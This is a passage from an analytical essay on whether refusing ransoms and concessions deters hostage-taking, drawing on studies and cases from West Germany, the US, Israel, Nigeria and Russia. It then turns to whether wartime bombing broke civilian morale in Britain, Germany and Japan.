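How kidnappers choose victims may explain more of the conflict between the studies. In some countries, criminal gangs seize whoever they can and sell the hostages to militant groups, which only then decide how to use them. A ransom from France could encourage such a gang to kidnap more foreigners, and the next victim might be an American. Ransoms would then increase kidnapping overall, but one country's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens. Comparisons between nationalities, such as New America's, would miss the effect almost entirely. Brandt and colleagues could still detect it, since a general increase in kidnapping would include more citizens of the country that paid. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility, although they found little sign that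 jihadists targeted particular nationalities.

If this explanation is right, refusal works best when many governments refuse together. A government that refuses while others pay gets only a small part of the benefit, and its citizens held hostage still face the consequences of its refusal.

### What happens to the hostages

What happens to hostages after a kidnapping is much less disputed. According to New America, 43 per cent of American hostages had died, were still captive or remained unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all Western hostages. Excluding cases with unknown outcomes, the figures are 28 and 12 per cent. New America's counts also show large differences in how many hostages were murdered by their captors and how many were freed by jihadist groups.

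| Nationality | Hostages, 2001–2016 | Murdered by captors | Share murdered | Share of jihadists' hostages freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (EU citizens only) |

Some of this difference surely reflects jihadists' hatred of the United States and Britain, which were fighting many of these groups. But Loertscher and Milton note that jihadists also saw France as an enemy, yet released a much higher share of its citizens. Comparing hostages held by the same group removes some other differences, such as how violent the captors were. In Syria, the Islamic State murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe.

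British cases also suggest that ransoms affect whether hostages survive. Jihadist groups murdered 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6 per cent. Jenkins notes that some of those other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private parties. A government's refusal is less dangerous to a hostage when the kidnappers will accept money from a family or an employer.

France provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010 French forces failed to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, and his captors murdered him. President Nicolas Sarkozy called the raid a turning point, and France then tried to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after the raid. But at least five of the 12, including Germaneau's, involved rescue attempts or reprisals for real or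 threatened raids. France also continued to pay some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014. The increase in deaths is therefore evidence about a tougher approach in general, and only partly about refusing to pay.

Rescue is the usual alternative for a government that won't make concessions, and it is dangerous. New America found that the hostage died in 20 per cent of attempts to rescue people held by jihadists. In 2014 the South African Pierre Korkie died during an American raid in Yemen, hours before his captors were due to release him for a ransom of $200,000.

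In studies published in 2020 and 2021, the psychologist Marc Mertes and his colleagues analysed hostage-takings from recent decades. They found that meeting even some of the demands reduced deaths among hostages and made a safe release more likely, according to his doctoral thesis, *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma* (2022). The effect may be smaller than the raw difference suggests, since governments are probably more willing to make concessions to kidnappers who seem ready to bargain, and those kidnappers might have been less likely to kill anyway.

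Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) discuss these results alongside the estimates of Brandt and colleagues in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, a later paper mainly about public opinion. They stress that neither refusing nor conceding has a certain result. Kidnappers sometimes free hostages after a refusal and may break their word after a concession, and a concession may not lead to more kidnappings. Mertes and colleagues are more confident than Jenkins or New America that refusal reduces kidnapping, but they rely on Brandt and colleagues for that conclusion and offer no new evidence of deterrence.

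### What a ransom buys

A ransom can endanger people other than future hostages. In late 2025 someone paid about $50 million to free a hostage from Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali and neighbouring countries. In August 2026, UN experts reported that the money "played a key role in financing the group's offensive across Mali" (Lewis, 2026, *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda’s Mali offensive, UN says*, Reuters). The experts identified neither the hostage nor the payer. Three regional sources told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates had paid, and that the kidnappers had freed an Emirati citizen and two other foreigners. An Emirati official did not address the details.

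Ransoms for foreigners are generally between $4 million and $6 million, so this payment was about ten times the usual amount. It was also nearly half of Britain's estimate of the ransoms collected by al-Qaeda affiliates and other Islamist extremist groups in the three and a half years before the UN's 2014 resolution. It equals more than $6,000 for each of JNIM's 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. Most of the money went to the group's units in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. A smaller part went to al-Qaeda's North African branch, which passed some on to the organisation's central leadership and its branch in Yemen. In April 2026 JNIM and its separatist allies attacked Mali's capital and a string of other towns, and killed the defence minister.

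The experts didn't explain how they had traced the money, although intelligence services brief them. The size of the payment is also uncertain. An account on the website Law in Action puts it at more than $20 million and says the deal also freed dozens of Islamist extremists from Malian prisons. Even the lower figure is several times the usual ransom.

The UN experts also think that ransoms have led to more kidnappings. The Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (February 2026) says that JNIM had abducted more than 20 foreigners around the capital, Bamako, and in southern Mali. It concludes that ransoms had encouraged the group to treat kidnapping as a key source of income, which made foreigners prime targets. This supports Brandt and colleagues' explanation for their results. But JNIM was also gaining territory and blockading Bamako's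 fuel supplies, and it would probably have kidnapped some of those people even if no one had paid a large ransom.

Mali is an extreme case. Briggs estimates that ransoms for Europeans made up only a few per cent of the Islamic State's income, so refusing to pay them would barely have limited what the group could do.

### Present hostages and future victims

Refusing to pay probably prevents some kidnappings, though far from all of them, and probably makes hostages more likely to die. A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. If a government that refuses to pay has ten citizens kidnapped every year, and their captors murder 18 per cent of them, as in the American cases, about 1.8 hostages die each year. If paying increased kidnappings by 87 per cent and cut the share of hostages murdered to 4 per cent, the figure for Westerners who were neither American nor British, kidnappers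 would take about 19 people a year and murder fewer than one. Paying would save roughly one life a year, but nearly nine more people would be kidnapped.

This calculation favors paying, because it attributes the whole difference in murders to ransom policy. If policy explained less than about three-fifths of the difference, the murders from extra kidnappings would outnumber the lives saved. The calculation also leaves out the people an armed group kills with the ransom money. In a case like Mali's, those deaths could easily outnumber the hostages saved. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger against a group that depends on ransoms than against one with plenty of other income.

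## When have governments that refuse concessions made them?

In HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life or Death Dramas*, Jenkins wrote that hardline policies are "easy to pronounce, hard to stick to in an actual incident." Governments that had promised to make no concessions have freed murderers, sold missiles and, by many accounts, paid millions in cash, though the same governments have let hostages die at other times.

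The cases below are all famous, so they are a poor sample. People remember an agonising deal or a bloody refusal, but a kidnapping that ends with a small secret payment may never be reported. These cases can help explain why governments make concessions, but they don't show how often this happens.

### West Germany, 1975 to 1977

On 27 February 1975, three days before an election in West Berlin, a militant group called the 2 June Movement kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the Christian Democratic candidate for mayor. It demanded the release of six prisoners, none of them convicted of murder. Helmut Kohl, who led Lorenz's party, wanted an exchange, and so did the city's Social Democratic mayor. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed, arguing that saving Lorenz's life came first. One of the six refused to leave prison. The other five flew to South Yemen on 3 March, and the kidnappers freed Lorenz the next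 day.

Seven weeks later, six members of the Red Army Faction (RAF), another left-wing militant group, seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and about a dozen hostages. They demanded the release of 26 prisoners, including the group's founders. Schmidt refused and offered only safe passage out of Sweden. The attackers murdered two diplomats before their explosives went off, apparently by accident, and ended the siege.

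The second demand was much larger, and it included people accused of murder. The hostages were officials whom few Germans had heard of, and the siege ended within a day, so nobody had time to campaign for them. The Lorenz exchange also counted against a deal, because Schmidt came to regard it as a mistake and another release so soon would have shown every militant group that kidnapping worked. Two of the freed prisoners, Verena Becker and Rolf Heissler, later joined the RAF. Courts convicted Heissler of murdering two Dutch customs officers and Becker of helping in the murder of West Germany's chief federal prosecutor.

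On 5 September 1977 the RAF kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the national employers' federation, after killing his driver and three police guards. It demanded the release of 11 prisoners. Schleyer was at least as prominent as Lorenz, and his captors released videos in which he appealed for his life. Schmidt and his advisers decided against an exchange but kept the decision secret. To give the police time to find Schleyer, they asked newspapers to stay silent, exchanged messages with the kidnappers through a lawyer in Geneva and sent an envoy to ask foreign governments whether they would accept the prisoners.

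His family tried to pay a ransom of $15 million, then asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the exchange, but the judges declined. They held that the state had to protect life but could choose how, because terrorists could plan around a response that the constitution fixed in advance. Their reasoning also weighs against an unbreakable promise to refuse, since they wanted the government to be free to judge each case.

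By then Palestinian hijackers had seized a Lufthansa airliner with more than 80 passengers to reinforce the RAF's demand. They murdered the captain, but on 18 October West German commandos stormed the plane in Mogadishu, Somalia, and freed the remaining hostages. Three imprisoned RAF leaders died in their cells that night, by suicide according to the official inquiries, and Schleyer's captors killed him.

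The RAF went on assassinating people into the 1990s but never again took hostages to free prisoners. Schmidt's refusal may have convinced the group that taking hostages was pointless. Another possible reason is that the leaders it had most wanted to free were dead.

### Missiles for hostages in Lebanon

In June 1985 militants from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, hijacked TWA flight 847, killed an American navy diver and demanded the release of 766 Lebanese prisoners held in Israel. President Reagan declared that America would never make concessions to terrorists. Three days after the last 39 hostages went free, Israel released a little under half of the prisoners. Gilbert notes that officials in both countries denied that the two releases were connected.

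Reagan's administration soon made a much larger concession. Groups close to Iran were holding several Americans in Lebanon, including the CIA's station chief in Beirut, and the hostages' relatives had pressed Reagan in person to do more. From August 1985 to the autumn of 1986, Iran received about 2,000 American anti-tank missiles, the first through Israel, and parts for anti-aircraft missiles. Officials described the sales as an opening to moderates in Tehran, and because the buyer was Iran, they could also tell themselves that they were giving the kidnappers nothing.

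Three hostages were released, one at a time, as the Iranians asked for more weapons. In September and October 1986, kidnappers in Lebanon seized three more Americans. This matches Sandler's remark that a government that gives in trades one hostage for another, although three cases are far too few to confirm it. A Lebanese magazine exposed the U.S. arms sales to Iran that November, and Reagan's approval rating fell by about 20 points within a month. He first denied trading arms for hostages, but in March 1987 he admitted that "the facts and the evidence" contradicted him.

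The sales might have continued longer if they had stayed secret. The scandal did not change the policy, and later administrations repeated the promise Reagan had broken. "Evasions aside, the policy stands," Jenkins wrote in his 2014 RAND commentary.

### Deals outside the rule

The United States made its next well-known exchanges openly, after deciding that the no-concessions policy did not apply to them. The Taliban captured Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl in Afghanistan in June 2009, and he spent almost five years in captivity. On 31 May 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five senior Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for Bergdahl, sending them to Qatar, which agreed to keep them there for a year. The administration cited his failing health and the duty to leave no soldier behind. It did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits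 federal spending for Congress, later concluded that the administration had broken the law.

Officials called the deal a wartime prisoner exchange. The label was reasonable but convenient, since Bergdahl's guards belonged to the Haqqani network, a Taliban faction that Washington had designated as a terrorist organisation in 2012. The label also affected what the government could offer. Jenkins wrote that Washington would have immediately rejected a demand for cash. All five prisoners took senior posts after the Taliban regained power in 2021, though the Taliban would very probably have won without them.

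Weeks after Bergdahl's release, the Islamic State murdered the journalist James Foley, whose ransom the U.S. government had refused to pay. Foley was a private citizen held by terrorists, the one kind of captive to whom the no-concessions rule clearly applied. Gilbert writes that a White House official had threatened Foley's parents while they were trying to free him.

The US no-concessions policy does not cover captives held by states. Russian customs officers arrested the American basketball player Brittney Griner at a Moscow airport in February 2022 for carrying cannabis oil, and a court sentenced her to nine years. Her wife, fellow players and supporters campaigned for her release. On 8 December 2022 President Biden exchanged her for Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer serving 25 years for conspiring to sell weapons to people he believed would use them to kill Americans. Russia refused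 to include Paul Whelan, another American prisoner, and Biden's officials said they could free only Griner or nobody.

Less than four months after the Griner exchange, Russia arrested the American reporter Evan Gershkovich. In August 2024 it released him, Whelan and 14 others in a swap for eight people, including an assassin serving a life sentence in Germany. The Griner exchange may have encouraged Gershkovich's arrest, but Russia had been holding Whelan since 2018, so it clearly already saw American prisoners as valuable.

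Gilbert recounts that when Iran released the journalist Jason Rezaian in 2016, the United States freed several Iranians who had violated sanctions and agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a dispute dating from the days of the Shah. Officials could call the money a debt that the country owed anyway. Even if it was, Iran received it as part of a larger bargain that brought prisoners home, and the timing meant the payment could work as a ransom.

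### European ransoms after the 2013 pledge

The G8 leaders rejected ransom payments at Lough Erne. Four months later, al-Qaeda's North African branch freed four Frenchmen it had kidnapped at a uranium mine in Niger three years earlier. *Le Monde* reported a payment of more than €20 million. French ministers denied that the state had paid.

In October 2014 Abu Sayyaf, an Islamist group in the Philippines, released two Germans after holding them for six months. It had demanded 250 million pesos, about $5.6 million, and an end to German support for the American-led campaign against the Islamic State. The group said it had received the whole sum. Germany did not confirm any payment and did not change its foreign policy. Two Italian aid workers came home from Syria in January 2015 amid reports that about €11 million had been paid for their release. Italy's foreign minister dismissed the reports.

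None of these reports proves who paid, and kidnappers have reason to exaggerate. But several governments gave similar denials about similar sums, and the hostages kept coming home. The pledge seems to have changed what governments admitted more than whether they paid. Jenkins argues in the RAND commentary that ministers pay quietly to end a hostage crisis because it can threaten their government's survival.

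Spain shows that quietly paying ransoms can defuse public pressure. Gilbert summarises research by Joel Simon of the Committee to Protect Journalists, who reports that Spain negotiates directly and pays, and that all the estimated 70 Spaniards taken by Islamist groups and Somali pirates came home alive. Spanish hostages' families rarely march or hang banners. One hostage's wife told Simon that people do not need to protest if they are confident the government is doing all it can.

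### Israel and Gilad Shalit

Israel has refused terrorists' demands in principle but has traded far more prisoners than any other democracy. In 1985 it released 1,150 prisoners for three soldiers. Its most famous exchange was for Corporal Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas and allied groups captured on 25 June 2006 after tunnelling out of Gaza. The army invaded Gaza within days but did not find him, and for five years the two sides argued through Egyptian and German mediators about which prisoners would go free and where they would live.

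Shalit's parents led many Israelis to see him almost as their own son, in a country where most Jewish teenagers are conscripted. In 2010 they led a 12-day march from their home in the north to Jerusalem, where they camped outside the prime minister's residence. Families of people murdered by prisoners on Hamas's list campaigned against a deal and asked the Supreme Court to stop it, without success. In October 2011 the cabinet approved the exchange by 26 votes to 3, and a poll for the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* found 79 per cent of Israelis in favour and 14 per cent opposed.

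Israel released 1,027 prisoners, including about 280 serving life sentences, in two groups. Benjamin Netanyahu, who had argued against such exchanges earlier in his career, said that upheaval in the Arab world might soon end the chance to bring Shalit home alive. He also pointed out that Israel had kept some of the most dangerous prisoners and sent many of the others to Gaza or abroad.

One of the freed men was Yahya Sinwar, who had served 22 years for murdering Palestinians he suspected of helping Israel. He became Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017 and planned the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed some 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Hamas might well have attacked under another leader. Still, the case illustrates why such deals are easier to make than to defend later. When Israel made the deal in 2011, the public knew Shalit but had no way to identify the people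 who would be killed in a later attack.

The government had tried to limit such deals. In 2008 the defence minister appointed a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to write rules for future exchanges. The committee withheld its report until Shalit was home, then reportedly recommended far stricter limits. The government never made them law.

### The Gaza agreements

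After the 2023 attack, Netanyahu's government set out to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. The two aims soon conflicted, because Hamas wanted an end to the war in exchange for the last hostages. Israel and Hamas made three main agreements.

| Agreement | Hostages freed alive | Palestinians freed | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 105, including 24 Thai and Filipino workers | 240, all women or teenagers | A week's truce and more aid |
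| January to March 2025 | 30, including five Thais; also eight bodies | About 1,800 | A ceasefire and partial withdrawal |
| October 2025 | 20; also the promised return of 28 bodies | More than 1,900 | A ceasefire and a further partial withdrawal |

The Israeli cabinet approved the first deal with only three votes against. Most of the Israelis freed were women and children, the prisoners Israel released were not senior militants, and the truce left Israel free to resume the war. Ministers argued that military pressure had forced Hamas to bargain. Later deals divided the ministers much more, because the next step was to stop fighting an enemy they had sworn to eliminate. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right minister of national security, boasted in January 2025 that his party had repeatedly used its power in the coalition to block an agreement.

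By then the public had long favoured one. In late February 2025, 73 per cent of Israelis supported moving to the second stage of that winter's agreement and freeing all the hostages, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Majority of Israelis Think PM Netanyahu Should Accept Responsibility for Oct 7*. The second stage was supposed to end the war. Instead, Israel resumed large-scale bombing on 18 March, and the remaining hostages spent another seven months in Gaza.

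In August 2025 the Israel Democracy Institute asked Israelis about a deal that would free every hostage in return for an end to the fighting and a complete withdrawal from Gaza. About two-thirds supported it, according to the institute's *Even on the Right, Largest Share of Israelis Support Hostage Deal*. The Jewish Independent's *Support for a hostage deal* reports that 62 per cent of Jewish and 81 per cent of Arab Israelis were in favour, and that support among Jews was 92 per cent on the left and 77 per cent in the political centre.

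The same poll also found that 49 per cent of Jewish Israelis approved the cabinet's decision to expand operations in Gaza, The Media Line reported. Tamar Hermann, who works on the institute's surveys, explained that many Israelis would bring the hostages home even if that required great sacrifices, but would back wider operations if no deal was possible. The question about a deal also assumed that it would certainly free every hostage, but Hamas could not offer that certainty in practice.

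Support for ending the war also does not always mean support for a concession. In a poll two years after the attack, 66 per cent said the time had come to end the war, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and some 65 per cent put freeing the hostages first, according to The Media Line's *Survey*. The danger to the hostages was the most common reason for wanting to stop, but only about half of Jewish Israelis and a third of Arab Israelis chose it, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War*. Others were tired of the fighting or opposed it for different reasons.

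The hostages' families organised within days of the attack. Tens of thousands of people joined their weekly demonstrations, newscasts counted the days in captivity, and many Israelis wore yellow ribbons (Shurafa, Magdy and Lidman, 2025, *Living hostages and Palestinian prisoners released as part of Gaza ceasefire*, Associated Press). Demonstrators accused Netanyahu of delaying a deal for political reasons, while he blamed Hamas. The campaign kept the hostages at the centre of politics for two years, but it could not bring down the governing coalition, whose members feared an election, though some feared a deal more than an election.

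Israel and Hamas reached the October 2025 agreement under heavy international pressure, with President Trump as its sponsor. Israel freed 250 people serving life sentences and about 1,700 Gazans it had held without charge (1,718 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hamas handed over all 20 living Israeli hostages*). Netanyahu met only part of Hamas's demand, and Israeli troops kept a wide strip of Gaza. Hamas refused to disarm. Trump told the Israeli parliament that the country had "won all that they can by force of arms", which let a government that had promised total victory describe an exchange as the result of that victory. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey on the Agreement to End the War* found that the national mood improved markedly within days.

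### Nigeria, 2025 and 2026

Nigeria has a stricter law against ransom payments than most countries. Since 2022, anyone who pays a ransom has risked up to 15 years in prison, although the authorities generally ignore payments by families. The government denies ever having paid a ransom, and three recent cases show how hard that is to check.

Gunmen abducted about 300 pupils and staff from St Mary's, a Catholic boarding school in Papiri, Nigeria, on 21 November 2025. Some 50 escaped, and the rest came home in two groups before Christmas. A presidential aide credited an operation "driven" by military intelligence, DW reported, but it was unclear how the authorities had secured the release. Two months later, four intelligence sources told the news agency AFP that the government had paid a "huge" ransom to the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to AFP's report, published in The Citizen as *Nigeria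 allegedly paid Boko Haram millions to free schoolchildren*, a helicopter took the money to a militant stronghold and the deal also freed two commanders.

The information minister replied that "no ransom was paid, and no militant commanders were freed", according to allAfrica's *Papiri Abductions* (2026), and pointed to contradictions in the report. The sources did disagree about the amount. One said 40 million naira for each captive, or about 9 billion for 230 people, while another put the total at 2 billion. But both said the government had paid, and AFP also described a leaked recording in which a bandit leader confirmed a payment for 340 schoolboys in 2020. The State Security Service denied any payment by its agents but added that nobody could stop a family from paying. The release and the negotiations before it are well established. The ransom is likely but unproven, and its size is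 unknown.

In May 2026 militants seized 39 pupils and seven teachers in Oyo State, in southwestern Nigeria. They wanted money, vehicles, Sharia-related laws and the release of two leaders of Ansaru, an offshoot of Boko Haram linked to al-Qaeda. According to security officials in allAfrica's *In Game Changer for Tinubu's Anti-Terrorism War, Troops Reject Deal* (2026), agents tracked down and detained several of the kidnappers' wives and children. The kidnappers offered to trade their captives for these relatives, but the government refused. By the officials' account, troops stormed the camp on 10 July and brought out all the surviving hostages, though one teacher had already been killed in captivity.

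President Bola Tinubu said that Nigeria had paid no ransom and made no concession (Nwafor, 2026, *Oyo Abduction*). Three weeks later he repeated this, saying "we said no deal" (ThisDay, 2026, *Tinubu*). But Zacchaeus Olatunde, one of the freed teachers, told a radio station that the kidnappers had let the captives go before soldiers reached them (Business Hallmark, 2026, *Rescued Oyo Teacher*).

If Olatunde is right, the outcome was closer to a release under pressure than a rescue. That would be consistent with refusal, since officials had told the kidnappers to free everyone unconditionally. It would also fit an unspoken exchange, because officials said afterwards that they would release the detained children who had done nothing wrong, but no source reports such a bargain. Nobody has claimed that the two Ansaru leaders went free, so the government seems to have refused the largest demand.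 A former security officer quoted in *Why FG refused to pay Oyo Kidnappers ransom* (Adesina, 2026) said that freeing one of the leaders would have strengthened the group and damaged cooperation with foreign intelligence services.

The third case is even less clear. Kidnappers seized 20 young people on their way to national service in Imo State on 1 October 2026 and freed them about a week later. According to allAfrica's *Police Chief Speaks On Alleged Ransom Payment for Freed 20 NYSC Members* (2026), the state's police commissioner said he knew of no ransom, although several parents said they had paid. One family that had contributed 6 million naira then said it had the money back and did not know whether the negotiators had ever handed it over, allAfrica's *Our N6m Ransom Has Been Returned* (2026) reported. Perhaps no ransom was paid, or perhaps somebody else paid it and the families got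 their money back.

### What the concessions had in common

The public could name and picture Lorenz, Shalit and Griner, and their governments traded prisoners for them. Refusing is harder when voters know who could die as a result. But Schleyer was just as well known, and his kidnappers killed him after Schmidt refused to trade.

Long captivity, too, has led to concessions in some cases but not others. The Shalit and Bergdahl families had years to campaign, and hopes of rescue ran out over that time, but Lorenz's kidnappers won the release of the prisoners they wanted in less than a week. The Islamic State seized the British journalist John Cantlie in 2012. Jenkins noted in HSToday that seven years later British officials thought he might still be alive but had been unable to free him. Time can also help a government that refuses concessions, as it did in Oyo, where agents used the weeks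 to find the kidnappers' relatives.

Organised families clearly influence how hard a government tries to help. Former hostages and a veteran human rights lawyer told Gilbert that a determined relative is the best predictor of official help. But that help doesn't always include concessions. Schleyer's family went to West Germany's highest court and lost, and Israel resumed bombing in March 2025 even though street protesters and polls supported the hostages' families. Families probably win concessions most often when a deal carries little political risk for the leader who makes it.

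Leaders reduce that risk by hiding a concession or calling it something else. The United States hid the arms sales and classed Bergdahl's release as a wartime exchange, and European ministers denied that ransoms had been paid. Gilbert writes that the FBI reportedly helped the family of Warren Weinstein, an American held by al-Qaeda, pay a ransom through a Pakistani middleman. Leaders find it much harder to agree to a release that nobody could disguise, such as that of Robert Kennedy's assassin, which the hostage-takers at Khartoum demanded. Concealment isn't always necessary, since Israel published the names of the prisoners it was freeing for Shalit. A government may also refuse a payment it could hide, as the United States did when it rejected a ransom for Foley that could have gone through a third party.

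The lack of a workable rescue seems to matter more. When hijackers took an airliner carrying Israelis and others to Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976, the Israeli cabinet voted to negotiate over the release of prisoners. It changed course only when the army produced a rescue plan, and commandos then freed nearly all of the roughly 100 hostages. In Gaza, soldiers rescued only eight hostages alive in two years, while about 160 came home through agreements or releases by Hamas. Yet a failed rescue does not always lead to a deal. The American government kept refusing concessions after its commandos raided the Islamic State's prison in Syria in July 2014 and found that the guards had moved Foley and the other hostages.

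A rescue can also be the riskier choice, and New America has recorded hostages who died during raids. But Nigerian officials decided to attack in Oyo partly because a retired general, Abubakar Rabbe, had died in captivity during long negotiations, after officials had rejected a plan to storm his kidnappers' hideout.

Every concession described here left the government in power. Lorenz's kidnappers demanded the release of only six prisoners, and even releasing 1,027 left Israel's army and institutions unchanged. When a group asked for changes to law or foreign policy, as in Oyo and the Philippines, governments refused that part of the demand. But governments also refused some demands that would not have threatened their power, such as the RAF's demand for 26 prisoners and the ransom for Foley.

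Three sieges in Russia tested no-concessions policies with far more hostages at risk. In June 1995, Chechen fighters seized a hospital in Budyonnovsk with well over 1,000 people inside and demanded that Russia end its war in Chechnya. After two assaults failed and more than 100 people had died, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin negotiated by telephone in front of television cameras. He granted a ceasefire, peace talks and safe passage, and the fighters released the hostages. The peace talks collapsed within months.

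Chechen militants made much the same demand at a Moscow theatre in 2002, with more than 800 hostages, and at a school in Beslan in 2004, with more than 1,100. President Vladimir Putin refused to withdraw from Chechnya both times. About 130 hostages died in Moscow, nearly all from the gas that Russian forces used to knock out the gunmen, and more than 330 people died in Beslan, over half of them children. All three sieges put a similar number of lives at risk. But by 2002, many Russians saw Budyonnovsk as a humiliation, and Putin had made reversing it central to his presidency.

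## Does bombing civilians break their will to resist?

Unlike a kidnapping, bombing cities endangers the voters themselves, and between the world wars many strategists expected voters to force their governments to make peace. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that a heavily bombed population would rise up and overthrow its rulers. Two years later the British officer J. F. C. Fuller imagined air raids that would drive Londoners mad with terror and bring down their government. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, claimed that bombing did twenty times as much harm to morale as to property. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through."

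The theory that bombing breaks civilians' will to resist has four steps: raids frighten people, fear and loss destroy their morale, demoralised people demand peace, and the government gives in. Each step may fail to produce the next, because frightened people may still want to fight, people who have lost hope may keep quiet, and a government may arrest those who speak up. Hardly any studies test all four steps. Hospital records provide some evidence about fear, and interviews about morale. Statistical comparisons of air campaigns usually relate the bombing directly to the government's decision.

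### The Blitz

In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health to expect three to four million cases of hysteria and other acute nervous conditions in the first six months of a war. German aircraft bombed London almost every night from early September to mid-November 1940 and attacked British cities heavily until the following May. Over the whole war about 63,000 British civilians died, and some 3.7 million houses suffered damage or destruction, according to Hammal, in *'Never Surrender'?*

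In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and Wessely found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, although they left open whether more people developed stress-related complaints such as indigestion without an ulcer. They think planners underestimated how well people would adapt, and how much it would help that so many had a role in the war effort. They also point out that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital, so admissions are a poor measure of fear, but the records do suggest that most frightened people kept functioning.

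Historians disagree about how frightened people were. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, contrasts the official historians, who reported no panic, with Angus Calder, who saw fear and paranoia close to panic in 1940. Clive Ponting attributed the "Blitz spirit" largely to propaganda and censorship. The Psychologist also describes thousands of people living in squalor in railway tunnels at Ramsgate, in Kent, many of whom refused to leave until the authorities sent in troops. But a doctor who treated 40 passengers after a bomb hit Bank Underground station in London found none of them hysterical.

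There is better evidence of what people asked for. The Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence unit collected reports on public feeling. According to OUPblog, people complained about inefficient local authorities, poor shelters, the lack of help for the homeless and the absence of anti-aircraft fire. These were political demands for better protection. A communist-led People's Convention, attended by about 2,000 delegates, did call for "a people's peace" in January 1941, but it won little support outside the far left.

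Reactions also varied between cities. In *The blitz, civilian morale and the city*, Beaven and Griffiths use the archive of the research organisation Mass-Observation to argue that morale depended on the pattern of the bombing and on whether working-class institutions survived it. None of this shows that bombing made the British more determined. Londoners were already at war with an enemy that had overrun France, and nobody can observe how determined they would have been that autumn without the raids.

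British officials nevertheless used the Blitz to predict how Germans would react to bombing. Government researchers who studied Hull and Birmingham found no breakdown of morale in either city. In March 1942, before they had finished their report, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell cited their research as evidence that losing a house damages morale more than almost anything else. He recommended destroying the houses in Germany's main cities.

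### What Germans said after the war

The best-known evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). In June and July 1945, its staff interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the American, British and French occupation zones. Some of the towns had escaped bombing, while others had received up to 50,000 tons of bombs. The staff used two questionnaires, one with direct questions about air raids and one that left the subject until the end to see whether people brought it up themselves.

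When Germans were asked what had been hardest for civilians during the war, 91 per cent named bombing and about one in ten named food shortages. More than a third of those who had been through a big raid described severe and lasting fear. By the beginning of 1944, about three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, and 58 per cent said that at some point they had not wanted to continue it. Morale in bombed and unbombed towns differed less than these figures might suggest.

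| Share of people who | Unbombed towns | Bombed towns |
|---|---|---|
| Named bombing as the hardest thing for civilians | 88% | 92% |
| Had been willing to accept unconditional surrender | 51% | 57% |
| Thought their own group had fared worse than others | 49% | 57% |
| Believed their leaders had the people's interests at heart | 62% | 48% (heavily bombed towns) |

The comparison understates the effect of the raids, because people in unbombed towns also heard the sirens, took in evacuees and expected to be next. It still shows that morale did not fall in proportion to the bombing. Morale was clearly lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, but no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of similar size with far less bombing. The researchers thought that the heaviest raids left people apathetic and that those with the lowest morale had often moved away.

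The interviews offer almost no support for the idea that bombing strengthened resistance. Researchers read 500 of them in full and found no one whose morale had risen permanently because of the raids, though in 2 per cent of cases it had risen temporarily. The researchers conceded that interviews during the war might have revealed more temporary rises.

A bigger problem is that defeated Germans were talking to an occupying power and had good reason to sound tired of Hitler. But evidence from the war years supports the same conclusion. Nazi officials around Munich reported in March 1944 that morale had reached a new low. Among some 2,200 foreign labourers who filled in questionnaires, 71 per cent of the French, 75 per cent of the Italians and 84 per cent of the Russians said bombing had convinced their German acquaintances that they couldn't continue.

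Most Germans nevertheless kept working. In September 1944 German industry lost about 15 per cent of its planned working hours, including sickness and holidays, and attributed only about a quarter of that loss to air raids. In 11 British war plants in the spring of 1941, absence averaged 7.4 per cent. The researchers estimated that Germans who turned up for work produced at least 10 per cent less than before, mostly because of low morale. Even with both losses, workers were doing about three-quarters of the planned work, although most Germans expected defeat.

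### Japan

American bombers destroyed an average of 43 per cent of Japan's 68 largest cities and, by official Japanese estimates, killed about 330,000 people. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey used interviewers of Japanese ancestry to question about 3,150 civilians in November and December 1945 for *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947). Air attack was the biggest single reason people gave for doubting victory, becoming certain of defeat and not wanting to continue the war. As in Germany, morale was only slightly lower among people who had experienced bombing than among those who had not.

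More than 8.5 million people left the cities, about a quarter of the urban population, and most went only when raids were imminent or had already destroyed their homes. About a third were war workers, but only one in nine of those workers said they left because their workplace had moved. About two in five workers admitted to missing more than 14 days of work during the war months of 1945. The disruption was much greater than in Germany, but the most common reason people gave for missing work was sickness, followed by the need to provide for their families.

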